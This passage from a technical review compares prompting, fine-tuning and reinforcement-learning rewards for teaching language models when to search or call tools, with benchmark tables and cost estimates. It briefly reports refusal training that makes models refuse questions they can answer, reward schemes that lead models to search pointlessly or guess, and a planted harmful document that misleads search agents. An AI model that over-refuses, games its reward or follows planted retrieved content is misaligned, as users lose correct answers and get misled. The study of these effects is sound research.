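Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, tested prompting and training on the same questions, along with MeCo, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. In MeCo, the model is asked whether it needs a tool, and a probe uses its hidden state to score its "yes" or "no" answer. The score determines whether the answer is accepted, with separate thresholds for "yes" and "no".

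The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 4,000 examples written by GPT-4-turbo. The table shows how often each approach made the right decision on Metatool, which tests whether a model can tell if a request needs a tool. The longer prompt added five examples and reasons for using tools.

| Model | Short prompt | Longer prompt | Short prompt with MeCo | Fine-tuned, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
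| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 61.9% | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 69.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8% | 84.6% | 79.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61.3% | 84.4% | | |

The two small models improved greatly with fine-tuning but little with the longer prompt. Llama-3-70B did better with the longer prompt alone than with fine-tuning and the short prompt, and combining fine-tuning with the longer prompt raised its score to only 86.0%. Training may therefore be less worthwhile for a model that can make good use of detailed instructions, at least when the decision depends on the type of request.

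Fine-tuning also transferred unevenly. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on requests that included a description of a tool, which was sometimes irrelevant. Its accuracy with the short prompt fell from 80.3% before fine-tuning to 61.0% after. On multi-turn conversations with no tool described, it rose from 50.0% to 77.0%. The model had apparently learned which requests tend to need a tool, but not how to check whether the tool provided was suitable.

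Li and colleagues tested whether models could decide when to search the web, using 150 questions about well-known facts and 150 about recent news. MeCo's probe raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 63% to 76%, but setting a threshold on the model's own probability of answering "yes" reached 75%. GPT-4-turbo scored slightly below the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4-turbo had more recent information and so searched less, which was counted as a mistake under the fixed labels. They evaluated only the decisions, so their results do not show how many searches the methods would save or whether the final answers would improve.

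### Running each question with and without search

Labels based on attempts without search show whether a model needs help with a question, but not whether a search would help. *When Should LLMs Search?* (Kim, 2026) tests both by comparing a single run without search to a single run with a compulsory search. Its labels are otherwise much like those of Tang and colleagues, and questions that the model fails both times count as unsolved.

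The right response depends on the type of question. The model needs to search to answer a question about Lothrop Stoddard's occupation (he was a writer and journalist). If a question is ambiguous, such as what the capital of Georgia is, the model should ask what the user means, and searching can lead it to pick one meaning too early. Kim first fine-tuned two small open models on the labels, then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on a better and a worse response to the same question to make the better one more likely.

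The score is the macro-F1. For searching, F1 combines precision (the share of searches that were needed) with recall (the share of needed searches that the model made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for searching and the F1 score for not searching. If half the questions need a search, a model that always searches scores 0.33. Before training, Gemma E2B and Qwen3.5-4B both scored about 0.71 when they could choose whether to search. After training, Gemma E2B scored 0.82 and Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.84.

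Gemma mainly learned to avoid needless searches, while Qwen also missed fewer necessary ones. According to Kim, the gains came from better decisions on individual questions, not just from a change in how often the models searched. The score excludes the unsolved questions, though abstaining may be the best response to some of them.

Other methods use similar comparisons to teach a model when to end a longer search. *CaRT* fine-tunes models on pairs of nearly identical attempts, where the model should stop in only one. *BOUND* (2026) pairs the right next step with a plausible wrong one, such as a further search when the model already has enough evidence. Its training set has 2,424 pairs from 983 questions.

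### When the labels are wrong

Labels can become outdated during fine-tuning, as they did when Tang and colleagues trained their model. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B a short preliminary round of training and then tested it again. The probability it gave to the right option rose on 69% of the exam questions where that probability had been below 0.5 before the training. Some of these rises may have been too small to change the label. To reduce the problem, Zhu and colleagues leave out "I don't know" examples on which the model improves in the preliminary round.

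*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gives another reason to distrust the label "unknown". A model can know a fact but rarely produce it, and reinforcement learning can make such facts easy to recall. If this training happens after the search labels are set, the model will search for facts it could now supply from memory.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and if it gets only one attempt per question, each lucky guess is labelled as something it knows. The smallest model in the experiments by Zhang, Diao and colleagues had an average precision of 25 on four-option exam questions, no better than guessing, so many of its "I am sure" labels were probably attached to lucky guesses. Repeated attempts reduce this error if the guesses are independent, since the chance of getting at least five out of ten right is 8% and the chance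 of getting nine right is close to zero, but they do not help if the model keeps making the same guess.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by also measuring how consistent the model's answers are. They favour consistent right answers as "known" examples and inconsistent wrong answers as "unknown" ones. But this tends to leave out questions to which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, including questions about facts that have changed since its training. The model then gets little training in treating these answers as unknown, although they most need a search.

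### Question patterns or self-knowledge

A fine-tuned model may only learn which kinds of question tend to get wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by keeping the grades in their training set but replacing the model's answers with wrong ones, so that the model could learn from the grades only which questions were hard. Its estimates were still moderately good, though clearly worse than after training on the original answers. In another test, Mistral-7B predicted Llama-2-7B's mistakes better than Llama-2-7B did.

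Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the training teaches more than question patterns, because the original answers made a clear difference. This finding supports methods that decide whether to retrieve before drafting an answer, such as that of Labruna and colleagues, less strongly, because they can use only the question and whatever knowledge it activates in the model.

### Too much refusal

Training a model to refuse unknown questions can also make it refuse known ones. Zhu and colleagues report that refusal training based only on right and wrong answers cut accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on the TriviaQA dataset and from 24.7% to 15.9% on questions from Google users. Some of this loss may be justified, because a model that refuses questions it answers correctly one time in five avoids four wrong answers for each right one it loses.

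Zhu and colleagues trace part of the problem to questions that have nearly the same hidden state but opposite labels. Choosing examples by consistency as well as correctness reduced these conflicts and, combined with the preliminary round, improved the models' overall performance. The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching models to refuse harmful requests first and unknown questions second substantially reduced their general ability and correct knowledge, while the reverse order preserved both.

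The same labelling error usually costs less if the model learns to search instead of refusing. With the amounts used earlier, refusing a question the model would have answered correctly costs 20 cents, while searching needlessly costs 4 cents. The difference shrinks when searching turns correct answers into wrong ones, as it did for some of the questions that Labruna and colleagues' model chose to answer directly.

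## Experiments that train the decision by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, rewards replace labels, so the developer's main choice is what to reward. Small differences in the reward have produced some models that look everything up and others that guess when they should search.

### Learning from groups of attempts

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program rewards each attempt, and GRPO compares that reward with the others in the group:

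advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same question, so the model is not penalised because a question is hard.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 minus 0.05 for each search, and a wrong answer earns 0. Four attempts at one question might turn out as follows, with an average reward of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

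| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Right | 1.00 | +0.70 |
| B | 1 | Right | 0.95 | +0.58 |
| C | 2 | Right | 0.90 | +0.45 |
| D | 0 | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

Attempt A did best, but this group still pushes the model towards searching. The advantages add up to −1.03 for the two attempts without a search and +1.03 for the two with searches. Answering from memory worked only half the time, and that outweighs the small penalty.

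The penalty has a much stronger effect when every attempt is right. If four right attempts use 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These figures are the same for a penalty of 0.01 or 0.25 per search, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Even a tiny penalty therefore strongly discourages searching on easy questions, and the model may also learn to search less on questions it can't answer.

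If all attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *CARE-PO* (2026) warns that rewards for efficiency can cause this. With a penalty of 0.5 per search, for example, a right answer after two searches earns 0, the same as a wrong one.

### Rewarding only right answers

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each search returned three passages. Of the seven sets of test questions, three ask for single facts and four require the model to combine several, for example to find the birth year of a film's director.

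The table gives the larger model's average exact match, the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word.

| Method | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Prompted to answer from memory | 18.1% |
| Prompted to search (Search-o1) | 20.6% |
| Prompted to search (IRCoT) | 23.9% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One retrieval for every question | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

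Jin and colleagues calculated the updates from only the model's own words, leaving out the retrieved passages that each attempt also contains. When they included the passages, the average fell to 34.3%. They also found that GRPO learned faster than PPO, an older method that trains a second model to predict rewards, but that GRPO's rewards collapsed after many steps.

The model searched more as training went on. Its prompt allowed it to call the search engine "if you find you lack some knowledge", but the reward did not penalise searches, so the model had no incentive to limit them to those cases. *AdaSearch* later tested the published 7-billion-parameter model and found that it searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

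Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, examined the individual steps Search-R1 took on the questions that combine several facts. In 27.7% of the steps where it searched, the model could have supplied the information itself. In the steps where it didn't search, it was wrong 34% of the time. So a model that searches too often can still skip a search it needs partway through a question.

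### Charging for each search

An obvious remedy is to reward right answers less when they take more searches. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, do this with a method called OTC. They assume that for each model and question there is a smallest number of searches that leads to a right answer. One version multiplies the reward for a right answer by

cos(mπ / (2m + c))

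where m is the number of searches and c controls how fast the reward falls. With c set to 4, a right answer earns 1 without searching, 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two. The GRPO version instead compares each right attempt with the fewest searches seen in any right attempt at the same question.

Wang and colleagues report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy, and up to 215.4% higher "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. Productivity is a poor guide to whether a model searches well, because it can rise while accuracy falls. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right with 100 searches has a productivity of 0.6, while one that gets only 45 right with 30 searches has a productivity of 1.5.

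*AdaTIR* (2026) reports a larger loss of accuracy under OTC, a 14.2% drop in exact match, although on mathematics rather than web search. According to *CARE-PO*, the target is also unstable, because it is the smallest observed number of calls, which shifts as the model changes. A lucky guess without searching makes this worse, because the target becomes zero and attempts in which the model sensibly searched receive less reward.

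Lin and colleagues tested a simpler version on Qwen2.5-3B, using the reward from the worked example. The model averaged 0.77 searches per question, compared with 1.64 for a model they trained with the outcome reward alone. However, only 36% of the answers it gave without searching were right. When asked which parish the Lincolnshire village of Southrey belongs to, it answered "Little Sleaford" from memory. A model that searched found the correct answer, Bardney, at once.

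Raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 made little difference. Searches fell from 0.77 to 0.67 per question, and accuracy from 33.2% to 32.1%. This fits GRPO's arithmetic, in which the size of the penalty cancels out on questions the model always gets right. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), like Tang and colleagues, warns against a strong penalty early in training.

MMSearch-R1, a 2025 system for questions about pictures, also combines an outcome reward with a search penalty. Its model can look up the image or run a text search. Its training set balances questions that need a search with questions that don't, because a set full of easy questions would teach the model that searching rarely helps. It matched the performance of a larger model with a fixed retrieval step while making over 30% fewer searches.

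### Bonuses for searching on hard questions

A penalty that applies only to right answers does nothing to encourage a search when the model is about to fail. IKEA, a 2025 method from Huang and colleagues, adds a small bonus for this case. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) gives the form of the bonuses, and Lin and colleagues give the amounts. With a limit of three searches, the rewards are:

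| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right without searching | 1.20 |
| Right after one search | 1.13 |
| Right after three searches | 1.00 |
| Wrong after searching | 0.05 |
| Wrong without searching | 0 |

When a model is likely to answer wrongly with or without searching, it gets a higher reward if it searches. This encourages it to keep searching early in training, when it still searches badly. But the reward scheme also encourages pointless searches on questions that no search can answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) notes that IKEA also uses a balanced set of questions and a prompt that favours answering from memory, so its results do not come from the reward alone.

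IKEA is also sensitive to its training settings. When Lin and colleagues used the original settings, the model searched 1.06 times per question and answered 32.3% correctly. When they kept the same reward but raised the learning rate, shortened the warm-up and made other changes, the model searched 0.88 times per question and answered 35.3% correctly.

Lin and colleagues also tried a more direct bonus. They measured the model's solve rate on each question before training, then added 0.5 to the reward if the model searched on questions with a rate below 0.5 or answered from memory on the rest. A wrong answer could therefore earn half the basic reward for a right one. When they raised the bonus from 0.1 to 1, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.8%. The measured solve rates also became outdated as the model learned, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

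Another approach changes what the model knows. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, R1-Searcher++ rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, then trains the model on the result so that it needs fewer searches later. This suits permanent facts better than facts that change.

### Rewarding confident queries

Wu, Zhang and colleagues base the reward on the model's confidence in its search queries instead of the number of searches. They measure confidence as the lowest probability that the model assigned to any token in its queries. An attempt with searches earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and this probability is above 0.4. A right answer without a search always earns 1.

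They compared this reward with the plain outcome reward on Qwen2.5-3B. Average accuracy was 34.4% with the confidence threshold and 30.9% without it. The share of steps with a needless search fell from 21.1% to 19.9%, and the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 worked almost as well as 0.4.

The effect on needless searches is small because the probability of a query measures how sure the model is about what to type, which is only loosely related to whether it should search. For example, a model can write the query "capital of France" with complete confidence even though it doesn't need to look up the answer.

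The method also depends on an earlier round of training. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues used the threshold from the start, the model did not learn to search effectively, so they began with the weights of a Search-R1 model. An untrained model writes uncertain queries, and under the threshold it receives no reward for those queries even when they lead to a right answer.

### Matching what the model believes to what it does

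Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, address the gap that Cheng and colleagues found between a model's signal of need and its decision to act. Before each search or answer, they ask the model separately whether it can answer confidently with what it has so far. Its belief is

belief = P(Yes) − P(No)

A step is consistent if the belief is positive and the model answers, or if the belief is negative and it searches. The reward for the whole attempt is

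reward = outcome × (1 + 0.1 × share of consistent steps)

A right answer with two consistent steps out of three receives a reward of 1.07. A wrong answer receives no reward, however consistent the steps were, so the model gains nothing from being confidently wrong on its training questions. The extra question about belief is needed only during training.

Qi and colleagues give examples of both kinds of mismatch. One model, trained by another method, was asked which 2004 film made an actor in *Kong: Skull Island* known. Its first search returned the answer, *Dead Man's Shoes*, and its belief was +0.998. It still kept searching, switched to another actor and answered wrongly. On a different question, the model was asked the nationality of the guitarist Vivian Campbell, who is Northern Irish. Its belief was −0.36, but it answered "American", the nationality of his band, without looking him up.

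The table compares MetaRAG with three other trained methods. HiPRAG uses a separate language model to judge each step, and GiGPO compares individual steps across attempts.

| Method | 3B model: accuracy | 3B model: searches | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 33.6% | 2.45 | 39.6% | 2.61 |
| HiPRAG | 36.6% | 1.75 | 42.9% | 2.17 |
| GiGPO | 39.8% | 1.32 | 43.9% | 1.25 |
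| MetaRAG | 41.7% | 1.60 | 45.4% | 1.74 |

Qi and colleagues ran GiGPO themselves but took the Search-R1 and HiPRAG figures from another paper, so the comparison with GiGPO is the fairest. MetaRAG was more accurate than GiGPO but searched more. An outside language model judged that MetaRAG answered too early on 30.1% of questions and GiGPO on 35.6%.

Besides rewarding consistency, Qi and colleagues changed how the model decides. They proposed a random action, either "search" or "answer", and told the model to check whether it was appropriate. With this step but without the consistency reward, the 3-billion-weight model scored 41.9% and searched 2.14 times per question. Adding the reward cut searches by a quarter and lowered the score by 0.2 points, so most of the gain in accuracy does not come from the reward.

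The checking instruction allows a limited comparison of prompting and training. When Qi and colleagues gave it to the GiGPO model without further training, accuracy went from 39.8% to 39.3%. The MetaRAG model, which was trained with the instruction, still scored 41.5% when they removed it. For this small model, the instruction helped during training but had almost no effect as a prompt alone.

The experiments on untrained models showed that a model's yes-or-no reply is a weak measure of what it knows. Replacing that reply with a signal drawn from several layers of hidden states raised accuracy from 41.7% to 42.5%. Qi and colleagues also tested how well the 7-billion-weight model's uncertainty separated questions it could answer from those it could not. On a scale where guessing scores 50, the model scored 59.5 before training, between 57.5 and 58.9 after training with the other three methods,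 and 60.2 after training with MetaRAG. The differences are small, but they suggest that training a model to search can make its uncertainty a slightly worse guide to what it knows.

### AdaSearch: two skills, trained separately

All these rewards are meant to teach a model to solve questions and, at the same time, to decide when to search. *AdaSearch* splits the training into two stages, each with a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for searching.

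In the first stage, the model practises answering under two prompts, one that restricts it to its memory and one that lets it search. It makes ten attempts at each question under the first prompt and five under the second. Each set forms its own GRPO group, so attempts from memory are never compared with attempts that use search, and the model improves at both.

In the second stage, Lin and colleagues measure how often the new model answers each question correctly from memory. They label a question "yes" (the model can answer it alone) if this rate is at least 0.5, and "no" otherwise. Here they accept any answer that contains the reference answer, so a correct but wordy reply is not counted as ignorance. The model then learns to reason about whether its knowledge is sufficient and to finish with "yes" or "no", with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label.

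When a user asks a question, the model first judges whether it needs to search. Based on that verdict, software then gives it the question again with either the memory prompt or the search prompt.

The training set had 8,192 questions, half of them easy for the model and half hard. The table gives average results on the seven question sets. F1 measures the search decisions, and higher is better.

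| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: exact match | Qwen2.5-3B: F1 | Qwen2.5-3B: searches | Llama-3.2-3B: exact match | Llama-3.2-3B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without search | 23.1 | 23.1 | 0 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Outcome reward (Search-R1) | 38.1 | 0.1 | 1.64 | 40.7 | 2.1 |
| Penalty per search | 33.2 | 47.3 | 0.77 | 36.2 | 53.4 |
| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1 | 51.3 | 1.00 | 36.6 | 55.8 |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 47.7 | 0.88 | 37.5 | 57.0 |
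| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 54.0 | 1.08 | 39.0 | 60.6 |
| AdaSearch, stages combined | 35.2 | 51.3 | | 37.7 | 58.6 |
| AdaSearch, supervised second stage | 37.0 | 51.1 | | 36.6 | 55.6 |

AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1 and was about two points less accurate. Its average response time was 20% shorter, even with the extra step. Searching less also reduced its exposure to bad pages. When Lin and colleagues planted a harmful document in the search results, it misled AdaSearch on 76.7% of questions and Search-R1 on 91.7%.

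AdaSearch's accuracy advantage over the other selective methods is less certain. When Lin and colleagues repeated the Qwen tests three times with some randomness, AdaSearch averaged 35.2% and IKEA 35.0%. The method that gives a bonus for the right decision also did better with a smaller bonus of 0.1. It reached 36.2% with 1.12 searches per question, almost the same as AdaSearch, though its F1 was lower at 49.5. Each method was also trained only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

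#### The supervised and combined variants

The supervised variant keeps the first stage but uses the second to train the model to copy the "yes" and "no" labels. On Qwen, this gave slightly better answers and slightly worse decisions than reinforcement learning. On Llama, both answers and decisions were worse. The variant also omits the reasoning before the verdict, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of reasoning. A developer could reasonably start with the supervised version because it is simpler to run.

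The combined variant trains all three prompts together and updates the labels as the model learns. It did worse than the two-stage version on both models, although fresh labels should have helped, possibly because solve rates change quickly early in training and the model has to learn a verdict that keeps shifting.

### What the F1 score measures

Lin and colleagues calculate F1 from precision and recall, as Kim does, but treat "no search needed" as the outcome to detect. Precision is the share of answers from memory that were correct. Recall is the share of questions the model could answer from memory that it did answer without searching.

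Search-R1 had the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest F1, at 0.1. A model that always searches never answers from memory, so its F1 is zero by definition. Search-R1's low F1 therefore shows only that it searched nearly every time.

The printed scores for models that never search appear to be too low. Such a model has a recall of 1, and its precision equals its accuracy, a, so the formula gives

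F1 = 2a / (1 + a)

For all of these models, the printed F1 equals a. Applying the formula to each question set and averaging gives about 36 for the Qwen model trained without search, instead of the printed 23.1, and about 44 for the Llama model, instead of 29.6. AdaSearch still scores higher, but its lead over a model that makes no decisions shrinks from 31 points to about 18 on Qwen and 17 on Llama.

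Rewarding memory also means that F1 can rise while a model gets worse. When Lin and colleagues raised the penalty per search from 0.05 to 0.25, F1 rose from 47.3 to 48.7 but accuracy fell. Conversely, raising AdaSearch's threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered F1 from 54.0 to 46.2 but raised accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8%, with 0.13 more searches per question. With the values used earlier (80 cents between a right and a wrong answer, 4 cents per search), the extra accuracy is worth 0.64 cents per question and the extra searches cost 0.52 cents, so the stricter threshold is slightly better for the user despite its much lower F1.

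Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it gives equal weight to questions that need a search and questions that don't. Always searching and never searching both score 50%. On Qwen, AdaSearch still led by a modest margin, scoring 76.3% against 74.0% for the decision bonus, 70.3% for IKEA and 69.7% for the penalty.

Neither measure accounts for whether a search would help. Lin and colleagues count a search as the correct decision on questions that nobody can answer, so AdaSearch scored 100% on these questions by searching every time. A model that declined to answer would serve users better.

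The decisions are also still poor in absolute terms. Only 45% of the answers that the Qwen version of AdaSearch gave from memory were exact matches. For instance, it confidently named "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" as the author of *Lady Audley's Secret*, a novel by Mary Elizabeth Braddon. With the values used earlier, answering from memory beats abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Exact match rejects some acceptable answers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 45% and 75%.

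### The missing comparison with a good search rule

These experiments compare different rewards much more thoroughly than they compare training with prompting. The prompted baselines for AdaSearch either always retrieve or never do, so none of them shows how the untrained model would behave with an optional search tool and a careful rule for when to use it. Jin and colleagues included two prompted search methods, but these are mainly instructions for searching in several steps.

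Weak prompts can also make training look better than it is. Jin and colleagues report an average exact match of 1.5% for Qwen2.5-3B when they prompted it to reason step by step without retrieval. Lin and colleagues report 19.1% for the same model, question sets and general method, but with their own prompt. A small model can fail an exact match by giving the correct answer in a full sentence, and training fixes this quickly. Some of the improvement over prompted models may therefore come from better formatting.

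The experiments also used small models, mostly with 3 to 7 billion weights. The largest model that Qi and colleagues trained had 14 billion, and with it MetaRAG scored 46.5% and GiGPO 45.6%. Larger models may follow written rules better, as Llama-3-70B did in the tests by Li and colleagues. The results for small models therefore don't show that training would beat a good rule on a leading assistant.

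Nearly all the experiments also used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, in which no fact changes, so the models could not learn that a fact they know well might have gone out of date.

### Training cost and the break-even point

The computing cost of this training is modest for a small model. Qi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model for 400 steps of 281 seconds on eight A100 GPUs:

400 × 281 seconds × 8 GPUs ≈ 250 GPU-hours

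At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $500. The same calculation gives about $440 for GiGPO and $930 for HiPRAG, excluding the cost of HiPRAG's outside judge. Other groups used similar equipment. Lin and colleagues ran most of their training on four A100s, and *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* used one machine with eight H20 GPUs.

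The saved searches repay the training after

questions = training cost / (searches saved per question × price per search)

The table uses a training cost of $500 for both methods, although AdaSearch's real cost may differ. Savings are relative to Search-R1. The table counts only search fees, because reading the results with a small self-hosted model costs very little.

| Method | Searches saved per question | Break-even at $5 per 1,000 searches | Break-even at $10 per 1,000 searches |
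|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSearch, 3B model | 0.56 | 179,000 questions | 89,000 questions |
| MetaRAG, 7B model | 0.87 | 115,000 questions | 57,000 questions |

A busy assistant would answer that many questions in days or weeks, but the pharmacy's assistant, which gets one question an hour, would need at least six years.

These figures leave out the searches made during training. MetaRAG trained for 400 steps, each with 256 questions and five attempts per question, or 512,000 attempts. At about 1.7 searches per attempt, that is about 870,000 searches. These cost almost nothing on a stored copy of Wikipedia, but at $10 per 1,000 on the live web they would cost $8,700, or 17 times as much as the GPUs. That would raise the break-even point to about 1.1 million questions. Adding an assumed $10,000 for an engineer's time would raise it by a similar amount. The price of live searches is a practical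 reason to train on an old, fixed collection, even though assistants have to work with a changing web.

Lower accuracy can cancel the savings from searching less. AdaSearch on Qwen was 2.1 points less accurate than Search-R1, and with the values used earlier, that loss costs 1.7 cents per question. At 1 cent per search, AdaSearch saves 0.56 cents per question, so the training never pays for itself. At 4 cents per search, it saves 2.2 cents, and the net gain repays $500 after about 89,000 questions. MetaRAG was more accurate than Search-R1, so it does not have this problem.

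The result also depends on what the developer would otherwise use. Search-R1 is an expensive baseline because it often searches several times per question. An assistant that retrieves exactly once per question searches less than AdaSearch, which averages 1.08 searches, so switching to AdaSearch would save no fees. The benefit would be higher accuracy, which was 36.0% for AdaSearch and 25.7% for the untrained model with a single retrieval. If a written rule could achieve half the saving at almost no cost, training would take twice as many questions to pay for itself.

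## Tests on facts that changed or appeared after training

Most of the training experiments use a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so they cannot test how a model handles questions about prices, office-holders and new books. Researchers have therefore built tests from facts that changed or appeared after a model's training, to see whether the model searches when it needs to and whether it then answers correctly.

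### Tests that go out of date

An early test of this kind is FreshQA, which Vu and colleagues described in *FreshLLMs* (2024). Its 600 questions include some whose answers never change and others whose answers change slowly or quickly. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), Hu, Singh and colleagues tested 13 models on a selection of the questions whose answers change. GPT-5.4 answered 34 of 49 questions correctly (69.4%) without search and 42 (85.7%) with it. A newer model's training data includes more recent text, so it can probably answer many questions without search that an older model would have had to look up.

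Answer keys also go out of date. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the mistakes in the keys of FreshQA and two similar test sets were answers that had once been right but were now outdated.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) avoids the first problem by using only facts published in the 90 days before the test was built. Without searching, every search agent tested got less than 2% of the 335 questions right. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of hard-to-find facts. The paper concludes that on the older test, agents had used the web partly to confirm what they already remembered. That is plausible, but the new questions may also be harder, since fewer pages cover a recent fact.

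Every question in *LiveBrowseComp* requires a search, so a model that always searches is not penalised. Testing whether a model can decide when to search also requires questions that it can answer without searching.

### Questions without a cue word

Pathirage and Srijomkwan built such a test with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions each cover one fact from a news article of 17 or 18 November 2025, and the other half cover general knowledge on similar themes. The last option is always "Not enough information to answer", so a model can abstain. Each model could use its vendor's search tool.

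They calculate one score for each half:

news score = (searched and right − not searched) / all news questions

familiar score = (right without searching − searched or abstained) / all familiar questions

The news score and the familiar score both run from −1 to 1. If the model answers correctly without searching and gives a sound reason, the answer counts as zero in the news score. The same answer counts as a success in the familiar score, but only if the reason is sound. Another language model judges the reasons.

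GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on 1% of the familiar ones. The table splits the news questions by whether they contain a temporal cue, such as a year, "November", "recent" or "today".

| Model | Searched: news with a cue | Searched: news without a cue | Searched: familiar | News score | Familiar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
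| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

A cue (a year or the word "latest") appears in 117 of the 200 news questions but in only one of the familiar questions, so a program that searched whenever it saw a cue would look fairly selective on this test. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast must have used more than these cues, because they still searched on about four in five of the news questions without one. Mistral Small almost never searched when a question had no cue.

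Mistral Small did not search on 152 news questions. It abstained on 90, got 42 right and got 20 wrong. It searched on 39 others and got 38 right, so searching would probably have let it answer many of the questions it declined.

Mistral Small was instructed not to search except for current or obscure matters. GPT-5 mini did not receive this rule, so its lead over Mistral Small could come from the model, the instructions or both. Grok 4 Fast did receive the rule, along with a stray sentence about extracting invoice data, and still searched often. The rule therefore doesn't suppress searching in every model, though it may have done so in Mistral Small. Running each model with and without the rule would separate the rule's effect from differences between the models.

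GPT-5 mini searched less when a question had no cue words, even without being given a rule about current information. This behaviour must come from its training or from hidden text that OpenAI adds, so removing the written rule does not remove the dependence on cue words.

#### Faulty measurements

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are unusable because the code recorded a search whenever Google's servers returned any reply, so it counted a search on all 400 questions. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are doubtful because the code inferred a search from the number of blocks in the output, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan had not kept the raw replies they needed to check this.

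Some questions are faulty too. A few refer to "the article" without naming it, which makes them unanswerable even with a search. One is based on a statement that the series *Landman* returned on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", which was a Tuesday. Others are easy to guess. With search turned off, models that chose to answer a news question were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice among the four substantive options, so some of the answers that count as under-searching were reasonable guesses.

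The familiar score depends heavily on the judge. If every right answer counts, whatever the reason given, all three models in the table score between 0.97 and 0.99.

### Questions that ask about the present

Models still miss some questions in which a cue word makes the need for a search obvious. In *Look It Up* (later revised with tests from August 2026), Kale (2025) rewrote questions about the past as questions about the present, such as who runs a company now. The answers to all 288 rewritten questions had changed since the models' cutoffs. The prompt did not encourage searching, and each model could search at most twice.

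No model got any question right without searching, so the fourth column of the table is the third divided by the second. The last column shows a different setup, in which software ran a Google search for every question and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Searched | Right | Right when it searched | Right with a compulsory Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 78% | 87.8% |
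| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 78% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 67% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 71% | 88.1% |

If GPT-5 had searched every time, as successfully as it did when it chose to search, its accuracy would have risen from 71% to about 78%. Compulsory search reached 91%, so missed searches explain only about a third of the difference. The rest comes from the queries the models wrote and the pages they got back. The two setups also used different search engines, so the comparison doesn't show that forcing the model to search is better in itself.

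Kale also tested the models on 783 questions about facts tied to a particular time before their training cutoffs, such as who led an organisation in 2016. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 87% of them, and its accuracy rose from 41% without a search tool to 75% with one. A rule limiting search to recent matters would have prevented many of these useful searches, because a model may never have learned an older fact. The figures for the other three models are inconsistent. GPT-5's reported accuracy without search is 75.5%, but its counts of right and wrong answers allow at most 47%.

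### Judging whether an answer can change

A search rule can tell the model to search whenever the answer may have changed, rather than relying on cue words. The model must then judge from memory which answers change. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested this judgement with EverGreenQA, a set of 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most came from users of a chat assistant, and linguists labelled each one as changeable or "evergreen", meaning its answer stays the same.

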